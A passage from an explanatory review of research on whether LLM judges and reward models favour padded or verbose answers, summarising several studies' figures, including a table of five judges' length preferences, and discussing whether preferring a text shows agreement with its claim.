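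Claude's advantage started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. A repetitive style could have contributed to the decline, because a later Claude model found more repeated rhetorical patterns in the two models' chats than in people's. But the decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, so people may have learned to distrust Claude rather than grown tired of its style.

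### Judge models and redundant text

Models that grade answers provide more controlled evidence, because researchers can show them the same answer with and without padding. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the numbered lists in a set of answers without adding information, then inserted each reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model usually preferred the padded answers, while GPT-4 rarely did. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

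*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) ran a similar test, padding answers by repeating some of their own text at the end. The judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, chose the padded version in 7.5% of English trials, 17.5% of Arabic and Swahili trials, and 25% of Hindi trials. Each language had only 40 trials, so the English figure represents three choices. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the original in the remaining trials. The test had two levels of padding, but the published formula adds one sentence at both, so the results can't show the effect of adding more padding.

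In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested longer padding on five larger judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length by adding elaboration but no new facts. The score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A judge that never declares a tie and chooses the longer answer 72% of the time would score +0.44.

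| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, chance could move a score near zero by up to about 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's result is not good evidence that it penalises padding. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for chance to explain easily. The two Gemini judges may have favoured the style of another Gemini model, but that wouldn't explain Llama's result. All five judges preferred a complete answer to a shortened version at least 88% of the time, so they could usually detect when length added something useful.

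The figures above contradict one passage in the paper, where Soumik writes that all five judges prefer concise answers. The figures come from a corrected calculation that separates the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its position. Soumik also tried several remedies, including step-by-step reasoning and a scoring guide, but none consistently reduced the preference for length across models.

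Two versions of the same answer are also hard to compare reliably. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models compare answers that one model had written to the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of these pairs when their order was reversed. A test of padding therefore needs many pairs, each shown in both orders.

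Other recent tests find that extra words can help an answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) added redundant but fluent text to one of two answers, and the verdicts of five open models moved towards that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points. A different prompting method reduced the shift to between 0 and 2 points. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that making an answer wordier without changing its meaning affected their verdicts more than changing the order of the answers did.

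### Whether newer judges penalise padding

A broader comparison suggests that length hardly affects newer judges' verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every model, the difference in length had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011).

But this test used ordinary answers with no added padding. A long answer could contain useful detail or empty elaboration, which could have opposite effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of only 0.0025 and 0.0011, although both strongly preferred the padded answers in Soumik's test. The correlations are also surprisingly uniform, since chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 comparisons. The calculation may therefore have cancelled out some of the effect.

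Detecting a penalty for padding requires a different design. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that a judge that penalizes padding makes a visible mistake only when the better answer is padded. If the worse answer is padded, the judge is right to reject it, whether or not the padding influenced the decision.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test of five reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. The models chose between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. Four of them picked the correct solution less often when it was verbose than when it was concise. One of these four picked it 71.0% of the time when it was verbose and 84.9% when it was concise, and for another the rates were 56.2% and 81.2%. The fifth model, based on the older DeBERTa design,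 picked the correct solution more often when it was verbose (83.7%) than when it was concise (49.5%).

The verbose solutions were two to three times as long and contained extra explanation and context, so these reward models may have penalised the added content rather than the length. Even so, this result is clearer evidence of a penalty than Claude Sonnet 4's small negative score. Some newer systems that score text seem to penalise wordiness, but some judge models still reward it. The studies show no consistent change since 2023, and they are hard to compare because they used different kinds of padding.

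### Preferring a text and believing its claim

A judge model's choice between a plain and a padded argument doesn't show whether it agrees with the argument's claim. Both versions of the case about caged hens conclude that buying the eggs is wrong, so a model could prefer the padded one whether or not it accepts that conclusion. Soumik's pairs have the same problem, because both answers made the same factual claims.

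A longer answer can also be more useful without being more convincing. Someone who asks for an overview of the debate about eggs may want to know what restaurant chains have promised, even if those promises have little to do with whether buying caged eggs is wrong. A judge that rewards this background isn't necessarily making a mistake. By contrast, padding tokens that made one model's message more persuasive to another changed the second model's answer.

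The ChangeMyView study comes closer to measuring belief, because each model judged whether a reply had changed its view, but the prompt had assigned that view. The assigned role affected the verdicts. When the same models judged the same replies as outside observers predicting the poster's reaction, all eight accepted fewer of them, and longer replies had less of an advantage. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of verdicts that accepted a reply the real poster had rejected fell from 37.6% to 8.6%.

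An experiment could measure both preference and agreement by asking a model which version of the case about hens it prefers, then showing it each version in a separate conversation and asking whether buying the eggs is wrong. If the model preferred the padded version but gave the same verdict after both, its preference would be a poor guide to its agreement.
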